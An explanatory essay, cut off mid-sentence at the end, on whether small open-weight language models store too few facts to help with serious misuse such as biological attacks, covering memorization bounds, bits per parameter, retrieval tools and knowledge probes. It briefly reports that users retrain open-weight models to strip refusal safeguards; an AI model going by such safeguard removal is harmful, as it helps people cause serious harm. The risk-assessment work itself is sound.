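# Stored knowledge, reasoning and misuse risk in small language models

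## Why a model's size might limit its misuse

A language model is an AI system that produces text. Anybody can download an open-weight model, run it offline and retrain it, and many are small enough for hardware that ordinary people own. "Small" has no agreed definition, but here it means fewer than about 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, a current family of open-weight models, includes two versions for phones and hobbyist computers and three for consumer graphics cards. Those three have 12, 26 and 31 billion parameters, so the largest is slightly above this cutoff.

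Before each release, the developer, or sometimes a regulator, has to judge whether the model could help a person do serious harm. That decision is close to final, because nobody can recall a model once copies are in circulation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but that motivated ones can still find a stored or reposted copy. Small models may be harder to remove than large ones, because a model on a laptop has no hosting company to receive a takedown request. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed in 2024 that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes size a factor in how well takedown requests work.

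Anyone judging a model's misuse risk can't rely on its refusals either. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that users have retrained to disable such safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls on developers to assess the most that a capable outsider could get a model to do with access to its weights. It sorts proposed releases into green (publish), yellow (restrict or stage the release) and red (suspend the release) zones, and would let models well below the state of the art through with simplified checks.

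A model too small to store dangerous knowledge would have a safeguard that users could not remove. Governments have used size as a rough guide to risk. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, singled out "dual-use" models for concern, and NTIA's *Open Model Weights Report* treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as falling outside that definition. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models are about 400 times larger than others. Whether parameter count indicates how dangerous a model is depends on what parameters do.

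### How developers make a model, and make it small

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its parameters (also called weights), and produces a probability for every word that might come next. Training sets the parameters. The model repeatedly predicts the next word in passages from a huge collection of text, and after each prediction the parameters are adjusted to make the correct word slightly more probable. The model picks up facts through this process, without anyone entering them by hand. If enough documents give the year a bridge opened, that year becomes the model's most likely answer. Researchers call facts that a model can state in this way parametric knowledge.

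Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant and to teach it to refuse. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, for good or bad purposes.

A model's size depends on more than the parameter count in its name, because developers can shrink a model in several ways. One is quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision, much as a person might round 3.14159 to 3.1. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two quantized models, the smaller of which has 20.9 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common format, these would take up about 42 gigabytes. OpenAI stored more than nine-tenths of them at 4.25 bits each, which reduces the file to under 14 gigabytes and lets the model run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. The parameter count stays the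 same, but those parameters have far fewer bits for storing information.

That model also has a mixture-of-experts design, meaning that much of its network consists of separate blocks, or "experts". It uses only a few of them for each word, so only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters are active at a time. The active count largely determines how fast such a model runs, and the total determines how much memory it needs. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model activates only 3.8 billion, according to the technology site The Decoder, so it could correctly be called either a 26-billion or a 4-billion model. A safety argument based on size therefore needs to specify whether it means total or active parameters.

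Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". According to the software blogger Sean Goedecke, this works so well because the student learns more from each sentence than it would from the text alone. Ordinary text shows only one correct next word, so a student that predicts "5" where the text has "five" takes the full penalty for a wrong answer. A teacher supplies its probabilities for all the candidates, including a high one for "5". Distillation is one reason developers keep fitting more reasoning into smaller models.

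Finally, retrieval gives a model information without changing its weights. Software fetches documents from the web or a private collection and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to answer.

### A fact and a skill

A model can't use reasoning alone to work out the year a minor road bridge in a provincial town opened. The style of the ironwork might suggest a period, but unless the model has stored the exact year, it has to guess. By contrast, a model that can do long division can work out that 8,437 divided by 13 is 649 even if it has never seen those two numbers together, and the same steps work for any other pair.

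*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) makes the distinction precise. It treats a fact as an entity, an attribute and a value, such as a bridge, its opening year and 1887. A fact is incompressible when nobody could derive, compute or infer its value from other facts or from regularities in language. Li gives the example of a founding year known only to lie between 1500 and 2025. There are about 500 possibilities, so specifying the right one takes about 9 bits of information, since 2 to the ninth power is 512. Better engineering can't reduce this, so storing the opening years of a thousand unrelated bridges takes about 9,000 bits.

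Skills differ from facts because one short procedure can handle endless cases. Li divides a model's parameters, at least in theory, into shares for facts, for procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and for language itself. Better training methods can shrink the shares for procedures and language, which frees room for facts or lets the developer build a smaller model with the same skills. The share for facts cannot shrink below what is needed to store the information in them.

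Stored knowledge and reasoning are not entirely separate, and most expertise combines them. Long division relies on the multiplication table, which a child learns as a list of facts. A mechanic who diagnoses an engine from its sound is using a skill built on memories of many other engines.

### The argument that size protects

In its simplest form the argument runs like this:

1. Some of the worst misuses need a lot of specialised facts, many of which appear in few documents.
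2. A model can state such a fact only if its weights hold it, and weights hold a limited amount (roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, on the estimates Li cites).
3. Training repeats common facts far more often than rare ones, so a small model's limited room goes mostly to common facts.
4. A small model therefore lacks the rare facts, and is of little use to someone planning one of these misuses.

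The conclusion covers only misuses that depend on knowledge, and many harmful uses don't. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a chapter of the 2024 report, notes that people already make child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images with models well below 10 billion parameters. Making these images doesn't require the model to recall obscure scientific papers.

Where knowledge does matter, some developers' tests fit the argument well. Google tested an earlier Gemma family with multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and with a separate knowledge test for chemical hazards. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the models' knowledge in these domains as low. Such tests are a reasonable way to find out what the weights hold, but concluding that a model is "of little use" also requires assuming that it can get its facts only from its weights.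 The four lines above leave out that assumption.

### The reply that a small model can look things up

A model with a search tool can look up facts it hasn't stored, just as a person can consult an encyclopedia. Some people in the field regard this as the natural design for a small model. The LessWrong post *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes the AI researcher's description of a "cognitive core" as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". Goedecke asks whether a model with 3 billion parameters or fewer could devote all its parameters to looking up facts and reasoning about them.

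Researchers have begun to train models for this directly. *Search From the Start* (2026) shares the size argument's premise that a model can store only so many facts, and treats it as a reason to keep facts outside the model, where people can also update them. Its models have between 360 million and 3.3 billion parameters and learn to search during their initial training. In the safety literature, Tse and colleagues apply the point to models whose developers removed hazardous material from the training data. Such filtering limits a model's stored knowledge but does not stop the model from using dangerous information that somebody supplies later.

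According to this reply, small models do lack rare facts, but the lack doesn't matter much. One weakness of the reply is that searching well takes some knowledge of the subject. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, observes that knowledge of a domain helps a language model write effective queries. A model with very little knowledge may also not recognise what it is missing.

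The relevant measure for safety is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the means they would otherwise have. A model that explains how to bleed a radiator provides almost none, because the first page of search results has the same instructions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that evaluations of dangerous capabilities typically use web search as the baseline, and suggests adding specialist textbooks and other existing models when the concern is a technically skilled attacker. Against such a baseline, the uplift from a small model with a search tool depends on how well it reasons, because it can add only skill, such as finding the right documents faster, connecting them, explaining them to a novice and working out why something went wrong.

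OpenAI took the possibility seriously when it considered releasing the gpt-oss models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes a version that OpenAI's researchers trained, with web browsing, to be as capable in biology as they could make it. A multiple-choice quiz and a test of this kind could produce very different results for the same small model.

### Why biology is the usual test case

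Both examples come from testing for biological risk, as does most of the evidence. One reason is that an infectious agent can spread far beyond where it is released. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) reports that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted biological, chemical or cyber attack as a credible concern. Bengio and colleagues report that the release policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. They also report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

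Biology is also a useful test of both arguments. It involves many specific facts, often found only in specialist papers, so if gaps in a model's knowledge limit misuse in any field, they should do so in biology. But laboratory work also depends on reasoning about failed experiments and on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and that is hard to convey in writing. Computer hacking would probably be a less revealing test, because much of it is coding skill.

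Nobody can directly test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues explain that national security laws, weapons treaties and the danger of publishing harmful information prevent it. Researchers instead use harmless substitutes, such as measuring whether a model helps people culture low-risk bacteria, and governments keep some of the relevant data secret. Even a good result in biology is therefore only indirect evidence about the risk of misuse.

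### The order of the tests

The arguments disagree about quantities that people can estimate. A sensible first step is to calculate how many facts a model of a given size could hold at best. Real models will fall short of that limit, so the next step is to quiz them to see how many facts they recall and how rare those facts are. Reasoning needs separate measurements because the counterargument depends on it. All these measurements are of little use for judging danger until someone has worked out what a misuse requires and which of those requirements a stored fact could meet.

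Two kinds of experiment test most directly whether a model's small size limits its misuse. In one, researchers give a small model search and other tools to see how far looking things up can make up for a poor memory. In the other, they remove hazardous documents from a model's training data to see how much dangerous capability disappears along with the facts, and how much returns when the model is given those documents. With these results, a developer or regulator can start to judge when small size is evidence of low risk.

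## Calculating how many facts a model can store

Simple counting gives an upper limit on how much a model can store, even before training. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit in a few lines.

### The counting bound

Three light switches have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible settings, so they can encode at most 8 different messages. A model with P parameters, each stored in b bits, is like a set of b × P switches, so its weights have 2^(bP) possible settings. Each setting is one possible model, with one set of answers.

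Now count the sets of facts that a model might have to learn. Picture a table with a row for each of N people and a column for each attribute, such as birthplace or occupation. If the attributes have V1, V2 and so on possible values, there are V1 × V2 × … ways to fill in one row. The number of ways to fill in the whole table is that product raised to the power N. Two different tables need two different settings of the weights, since one setting can't give both sets of answers. The settings must therefore be at least as numerous as the tables. Taking logarithms to base 2 of both counts gives:

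P ≥ (N ÷ b) × (log2 V1 + log2 V2 + …)

The sum in brackets is the number of bits in one person's row. The formula multiplies it by the number of people and divides by the number of bits in a parameter, so twice as many people need twice as many parameters.

In the tables that Houliston and colleagues used, a birthplace has 7 possible values, a birth date 16,800, an address 213 and an occupation 100. The base-2 logarithms of these counts give the bits needed for each fact, about 2.8, 14.0, 7.7 and 6.6. That is about 31 bits per person, nearly half of them for the birth date. A model that used every bit of its 16-bit parameters could store one person's facts in about two parameters. Trained models store only about 2 bits per parameter in the experiments described below, so each person takes about 16 parameters, an average of 4 per fact.

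To see what training achieves, the researchers built models with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters and looked for the smallest that could recall 95% of a table. Each extra fact required 8.14 more parameters, or about 33 per person, which is twice the estimate of 16. The models therefore stored slightly less than 1 bit per parameter. The number of parameters needed rises almost linearly with the number of facts, as the theory predicts, though the relationship is more curved for the smallest tables. The slope depends on how well training uses the weights, which can't be predicted by counting.

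The bound also assumes that facts are independent of one another. When the researchers made relatives share a birthplace, an address and an occupation, the models needed fewer parameters because they could store those facts once per family. The bound applies only to facts stored in the weights. The same paper proves that a model that can query a database can recall any number of facts without more parameters.

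### How many bits a parameter holds

The figure of 2 bits comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, who invented biographies for up to 10 million people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random, so that a model could not guess one from another. Each person's facts, excluding the name, contained 47.6 bits of information. A program wrote the facts as English sentences, varying the wording and order. The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on only these biographies.

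Their score depends on how much probability a model gives to the correct value, not just on whether its answer is right, so it counts partial knowledge. For example, a model that has narrowed a birth city down from 200 candidates to 2 has stored all but one of the bits needed to identify it. By this measure, the best models held 2 bits per parameter and none held more than 2.3, whether the networks were deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Most models could also use the facts they stored. After some training on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half nearly as well as they could complete the original sentences.

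Reaching 2 bits per parameter required each fact to appear 1,000 times during training, usually in different words. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Few specialised facts appear 1,000 times in a normal training collection, so 2 bits is an optimistic figure for the rare knowledge that the size argument is about.

Quantization can reduce capacity further. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the weights of trained 16-bit models to 8 bits caused almost no loss of capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. For a model with the 20.9 billion parameters of OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model, that would reduce capacity from 42 billion bits to 15 billion. The lower figure may be too pessimistic for gpt-oss itself, because the experiment used a single software package and quantized models only after training. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that quantizing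 during training may preserve more capacity.

The same experiments suggest that total parameters are a better guide than active parameters to how much a mixture-of-experts model can store. A test model with 32 experts in each layer used only 8.8% of its parameters for any one word, yet its capacity per total parameter was just 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. If that holds at larger sizes, the Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active, can store as much as an ordinary model with 20 billion. An estimate based on its active parameters would be about five times too low.

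Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher number by training small models on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048, so a symbol carries 11 bits and a string carries 704. Because the strings have no pattern, a model can predict them only by storing them. The researchers gave each model more and more strings until the amount it had stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

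The two experiments probably differ partly because a model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and how to extract facts from them, which uses capacity that a model trained on random strings can use for storage, but this is not settled. The result also depends on the network and how it is trained. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the Morris method with random labels instead of strings and found 0.785 bits per parameter. In all three studies, capacity rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the number of bits stored per parameter varies more than fourfold between them.

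The range matters because a safety argument needs to establish the most a model could hold. Morris and colleagues describe their measurement as a lower bound, because training may not find the best setting of the weights. The only proven ceiling is b, the number of bits the computer uses to store each parameter. For a 16-bit model with 8 billion parameters, that ceiling is 128 billion bits, while the measured rates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter give 16 billion and 29 billion bits. A cautious estimate would use the higher measured rate, though only the ceiling guarantees that the model can hold no more.

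### Real facts are harder to store

Invented biographies and random strings are tidier than the facts people care about. For *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a commercial table of about 10 million real companies, with details such as founding dates and legal representatives, and then facts from Wikidata, a public database. They also found that capacity grows linearly with model size. A line fitted to their small models correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger.

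Lu and colleagues extended the Wikidata line to estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise all 15 billion facts in the database after 100 passes through them. The estimate is rough, because such a model would be more than a thousand times larger than any they trained. It works out at 67 parameters per fact, compared with 8 in the experiment by Houliston and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from training time, since Lu and colleagues found that capacity keeps growing until about 1,000 passes. Each Wikidata fact may also contain more bits, because many of the values are names or numbers with a huge range of possibilities.

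Their experiments also show waste that the counting bound does not account for. The models stored the link from a company to its registration number and the link from the number back to the company as if they were unrelated facts, although in principle the second should need no extra room. They also stored differences as separate facts, even though they could have calculated them from facts already learned. They saved room only in special cases, such as a company's type and the code for that type. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could memorise almost nothing accurately, whereas developers usually show a model most of their text once. A fact that appears in a single document therefore has little chance of being stored reliably.

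### When there are more facts than room

The counting bound applies to perfect recall, but a model can also remember facts imperfectly. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) use rate-distortion theory to calculate how accurate such a memory can be. This branch of information theory studies how far a message can be compressed if some errors are acceptable.

Suppose that every question has K equally likely answers and that no answer gives a clue to any other. Storing one answer perfectly takes log2 K bits. With 10 possible answers that is 3.32 bits, so a memory of 160 bits can hold 48 facts without error. If the memory has to cover more than 48 facts, some of its answers will be wrong. For a share D of wrong answers, the fewest bits per fact that will do is:

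R(D) = log2 K − h(D) − D × log2(K − 1)

The formula can be understood by treating a perfect record as a faulty record plus a list of corrections. The list must identify the wrong answers, which takes h(D) bits per fact, where h(D) = −D log2 D − (1 − D) log2(1 − D). It must also give the right answer for each, out of the K − 1 that remain. A memory that is allowed some errors doesn't need the list, so the formula subtracts the number of bits the list would take.

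Recall gets worse gradually as facts are added. In the 160-bit example, an ideal memory that covers 50 facts gets 1% of them wrong. At 500 facts it gets 65% wrong, and at 2,000 facts 79%, approaching the 90% error rate of pure guessing. At 500 facts it still gives about 174 right answers, while a memory that stored 48 facts perfectly and guessed the rest would give about 93. The limit of 48 therefore applies only to facts held reliably. A memory that stores more facts less accurately can give more right answers, but the person asking can't tell which ones are right.

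The full bound adds the facts that a model never met in training. If there are N possible questions and training covered M of them, then with a memory of B bits the overall error rate is at least:

(M ÷ N) × D* + (1 − M ÷ N) × (1 − 1 ÷ K)

Here D* is the lowest error rate possible with B ÷ M bits per fact. If training covered 500 of 5,000 questions, the 160-bit memory gets 65% of those 500 wrong and 90% of the other 4,500, or 87.5% overall. A wrong answer on a quiz can therefore mean either that the fact was missing from training or that the model had too little memory to store it.

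Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models, including one with 8 billion parameters. They taught the models invented facts through adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. As the number of facts grew, the models made more mistakes on facts they had been taught, though larger adapters delayed the decline. Recall failed sooner when the researchers rephrased the questions. These results broadly fit the theory, but the researchers warn against reading B as a parameter count. The theory can also overestimate how many facts a model can store, because it counts the memory needed for the answers but not for recording which question each answer belongs to. For facts that follow from other facts, it can underestimate the number, since these need less room than independent ones.

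### Does a logarithmic law change the estimate?

A recent finding seems at first to contradict this. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that represent each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers whose length is called the dimension. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest dimension at which a one-layer transformer could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. Over sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, so doubling a large set added only about 2 to the dimension. If whole models followed this rule, a small increase in size would let a model store vastly more facts, and small models could store almost anything.

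Their largest experiment shows why whole models don't follow it. The experiment used 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. Each answer was one of those entities, so it carried 14 bits, and the whole set carried about 700,000. The network succeeded with a dimension of 19, which gave its layer 4,617 parameters. If the layer had held all the information, each parameter would have stored more than 150 bits, but computers normally keep such numbers in 32 bits or fewer. Most of the information must therefore have been outside that layer.

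The embedding table, the part of a transformer that holds the list of numbers for each entity, had a row of 19 numbers for every entity and relation. This came to about 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the total. The table also grew in step with the number of facts, because larger sets involved more entities. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, their six largest experiments give between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, and the figure levels off as the sets grow. Although the dimension grows logarithmically, the total number of parameters still grows roughly linearly with the number of facts.

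The experiment strengthens the case for a figure near 2. Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier researchers trained too briefly and tuned their models too little. They showed each fact up to 40,000 times, 40 times as often as Allen-Zhu and Li, and tuned the training settings far more thoroughly, but their total was still close to the older one. Commercial models have a fixed vocabulary, so their embedding tables don't grow as they learn about more people or places. Basareh and colleagues did not test whether the logarithmic pattern holds in that case. It could not continue indefinitely, because a table of fixed size holds a fixed number of bits and the layers would have to store everything else.

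Basareh and colleagues cite an older proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorise N facts with a number of parameters close to the square root of N. A million independent yes-or-no facts would then need around 1,000 parameters. Those facts contain a million bits, so each parameter would have to store about 1,000 bits. The proof therefore describes networks with extremely precise weights. The counting bound still applies to networks with 16 bits or fewer per weight.

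### One subject's share of the total

The bound has a serious weakness as a safety argument because it limits only how many facts a model can store, not which facts. The limit is also high. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the 14 billion bits in a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters would exceed all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

If the research literature of a harmless field, such as bridge engineering, consists of 10,000 papers of 5,000 words each, with 6 characters per word including the space, it contains 300 million characters. English is repetitive enough to compress well, so we can assume that each character carries about 1 bit of information. At 2 bits per parameter, those 300 million bits would fit into 150 million parameters, or about 2% of a model with 8 billion.

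Changing the storage rate or the size of the model makes less difference than one might expect:

| Bits stored per parameter | Parameters needed | Share of a 1-billion model | Share of an 8-billion model | Share of a 30-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (random strings) | 83 million | 8% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2 (1,000 exposures) | 150 million | 15% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 (100 exposures) | 300 million | 30% | 4% | 1% |
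| 0.7 (rounded to 4 bits) | 430 million | 43% | 5% | 1.4% |

The calculation overstates the number of parameters needed, because it allows for storing the papers nearly word for word. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 20.5 billion words of Wikipedia and textbooks contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits a word. At that rate, the 50 million words on bridges contain 34 million bits, which would take up 17 million parameters. Research papers probably contain more knowledge per word than textbooks, but even several times that many parameters would be a small fraction of an 8-billion-parameter model.

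These figures do not rule out a model of ordinary size having room for a particular specialised field. The bound excludes a whole literature only for very small models, with perhaps a hundred million parameters or fewer. It is much more useful for challenging claims of broad knowledge, such as that an 8-billion-parameter model might have memorised all of Wikidata.

### How training divides the room

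Competition from everything else in the training data usually keeps a specialised field out of a small model. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare training to packing a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. Training lowers a model's average prediction error, so the model's capacity goes to whatever lowers that error most per bit. Common patterns of English help with almost every sentence, while the opening year of a minor bridge helps with very few. As a model grows, it exhausts the most useful general patterns, and each further pattern reduces the error by less, until storing a rare fact reduces it more per bit than learning another pattern.

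If all the facts in a collection are about equally common, they reach that point together, and the model goes from recalling almost none of them to recalling most. The researchers observed this jump when they mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% or less of its training text, and about 80% when they made up 40%. Longer training didn't help below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a mixture with 20% biographies, recalled almost nothing even after about 3,000 exposures to each person. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, which had no competing text, 1,000 exposures were enough to fill a model to capacity.

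The theory also gives a rule for how common a fact must be before a model of a given size will learn it. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, a model one-tenth the size needed facts to be about 14 times as common. This is the best support so far for the claim that small models lack rare facts. A small model can have plenty of room for facts about a field and still learn none of them, because training fills that room with other things.

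A developer can change that outcome without making the model larger. In one test, Gu and colleagues removed half of the biographies but kept the total amount of biographical text the same, so each remaining person appeared twice as often. Recall across all the original people, including those removed, rose from almost nothing to 37%, with little loss of general ability. Labelling useful text can also help. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was useless facts, the capacity for useful ones fell twentyfold, but it fell only twofold if every useful passage began with a marker, much as a Wikipedia article might begin with the site's name. A model built for engineers, with engineering papers making up much of its training data, could therefore store far more facts about bridges than a general model several times its size.

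Fine-tuning can add facts after training, but it weakens some of the model's other abilities. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned trained models with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters until they could recall up to 50,000 invented facts. The models became worse at choosing sensible endings for everyday sentences, and the smallest models declined most. Fine-tuning probably overwrites weights that the model was using for other purposes. Lack of room is an unlikely explanation, since 50,000 of these facts contain about 390,000 bits, a tiny fraction of what an 8-billion-parameter model can store. Lu and colleagues similarly found that learning a new set of facts erased much of the previous set.

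Such jumps also make it risky to judge a large model by a smaller one from the same family. A developer might find that the 1-billion-parameter version knows almost nothing about a field and expect the 8-billion version to know slightly more, when the larger model has crossed the threshold and recalls most of it. Gu and colleagues expect the change to be less abrupt with real literature, which mixes simple facts with more complex material that may be harder to learn and have a different threshold. A model still learns a fact only if it is common enough, so a small model may know a field's textbook facts but hardly any of the details that appear in only a few papers.

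## Measuring how many facts a model recalls

To find out which facts a model has learned, evaluators turn off its search tools and quiz it. The answers should be short enough to check and impossible to work out by reasoning. Scores on many well-known tests also depend on reasoning, so those tests are poor measures of memory. Li found that model size accounted for only 52% of the variation in 30 open-weight models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 90% on a test of pure recall.

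Multiple-choice questions also reward guessing. Suppose each question has four options and a model knows 20 answers out of 100. If it guesses the other 80, it will get about 20 of them right and score about 40%. In general, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses among K options scores k + (1 − k) ÷ K on average. An evaluator can solve this for k, but the result will be too high if the model can rule out some of the options when it guesses.

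SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, asks for short answers without offering options. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that some of the official answers were wrong and that many of the 4,326 questions were nearly the same, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, favouring ones that three large models had answered wrongly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 55.6 out of 100. Most small models would probably score very low, so the test wouldn't measure how many easier facts they know.

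That score also depends on how often a model declines to answer. It combines the share of all questions that the model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right, using the formula 2C ÷ (N + A) for C correct answers, N questions and A attempts. A model that attempts all 100 questions and gets 40 right scores 40%, while a model that attempts 50 and gets 36 right scores 48%, despite giving fewer correct answers. The score is reasonable for grading a product, since wrong answers mislead users, but anyone judging misuse also needs the number of correct answers.

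### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes cover a wider range of facts, from those that almost every model can recall to those that almost none can. The 1,400 questions form seven tiers of 200. OpenAI's GPT-5 generated most of the easy ones. Li took the hard ones from Wikidata and databases of computer scientists, because a model can't reliably generate questions about facts it can't recall.

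The tiers depend on six reference models. Five are open-weight models with 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is undisclosed. Each question goes into the tier of the smallest reference model that answers it correctly, and questions that none of the six answers correctly go into tier 7. For example, the capital of Norway is in tier 1, the founding year of Hunan Normal University is in tier 3, and the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada) is in tier 7.

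Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model answered them correctly and a larger one didn't, which usually means that a question is ambiguous. This filter, like the tiers themselves, builds part of the link between size and recall into the test. But the link also holds across dozens of models that weren't used to choose the questions, so the filter can't explain all of it.

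Li used 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, to fit a line. For a model with N billion parameters, the expected score, averaged over the seven tiers, is:

score = 24.2% + 15.9% × log10 N

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points, and each doubling adds about 5. The line predicts 39% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 54% for one with 80 billion. It can also be used to estimate a model's size from its score. The largest Gemma 4 model scored 47%, which gives an estimate of 27 billion parameters, fairly close to its true 31 billion. These estimates are coarse, with a 90% interval that runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it, or roughly 8 to 87 billion for this model.

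The sizes of open-weight models are already known, but the line still helps identify models that recall more or fewer facts than their size suggests. GLM-4.7-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 30 billion parameters but scored like a model with 75 billion. Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, scored like one with 23 billion. Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B has 80 billion parameters in total but scored like a model with 6 billion or fewer. A rule based on parameter count alone would misjudge how much all three recall.

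The scores also support counting total rather than active parameters in mixture-of-experts models. Across 41 such models, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in scores, and active parameters account for 41%. The gap may be partly because many of these models have similar active counts, which makes any relationship harder to see. The Gemma 4 model with 26 billion total parameters scored like an ordinary model with 21 billion, close to the 20 billion that the experiments with invented biographies suggest. The 90% interval for the 21 billion estimate starts at about 6.6 billion, well above the model's 3.8 billion active parameters.

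### An outside check of the scores

The first version of Li's paper attracted attention because it estimated the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two outside researchers, whom Li thanks in the revised paper, reran the code and found that it did not match its written description.

That version subtracted a mark for each wrong answer. A model that got 10% of a tier right and 80% wrong should have scored −70%. However, the code raised all negative scores to zero, which the paper's text ruled out. Small models give more wrong answers, so this raised their scores most, lifting the lower end of the line and making it flatter. On a flatter line, a model has to be much larger to reach a given high score, so the size estimates for the best commercial models became enormous.

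The researchers also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4% of the total, as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about a computer scientist who shares a name with another researcher. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 8.3 trillion. The researchers took this drop as evidence that the method can't reliably estimate the size of commercial models, and they did not offer 1.5 trillion as the true size.

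Li accepted the criticism and tried 12 combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. In the revised paper, Li no longer subtracts marks for wrong answers, which avoids negative scores, and gives ranges instead of single figures, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5. Li also removed 89 faulty questions, but this mattered much less than the scoring rule, changing the estimates for large commercial models by less than 5%.

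The general link between size and recall still held in the outside check, though the fit was looser. Li's finding that newer models recall no more facts than older ones of the same size also held. The dispute matters less for small open models, because their sizes are public and their revised scores are the share of questions they answered correctly, with half marks for some partly correct answers.

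Faulty questions remain a problem in tests of obscure knowledge, because reference sources are often least reliable on obscure subjects. In Li's checks, only a quarter of Wikidata's headquarters entries for obscure organisations were right. Wrong official answers make models appear to know less than they do. When Li corrected the official answers to five tier 7 questions, all five moved down to tier 5, because some reference models had already been answering them correctly.

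### How the amount written about a subject affects recall

A model's recall also depends on how often its training text states a fact. Thousands of documents may mention a famous bridge, but few give its opening year. For well-known places and institutions, the models Li tested recalled the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. For obscure ones, both figures were below 30%. Models recalled the founding years of academic journals more often than the journals' prominence would predict, perhaps because so many citations and library records contain publication dates. They were worse at the opening years of bridges.

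Entire specialties differ in the same way. Li's models recognised 44% of researchers in programming languages but only 18% of those in computer architecture, although the computer architecture researchers had slightly more citations on average. Li suggests that the difference comes from the tutorials, course materials and software documentation that surround some fields. The number of research papers in a field can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model recalls about it.

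Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service looked up each reference and scored how well its title, authors and other details matched a real work. Another model judged whether the reference was relevant. Multiplying the two scores gave each reference a quality score between 0 and 1. One author co-founded the look-up service, so the other four checked it against human ratings. The service agreed with 94% of the ratings and never accepted an invented reference.

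For 16 models without a mixture-of-experts design, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was:

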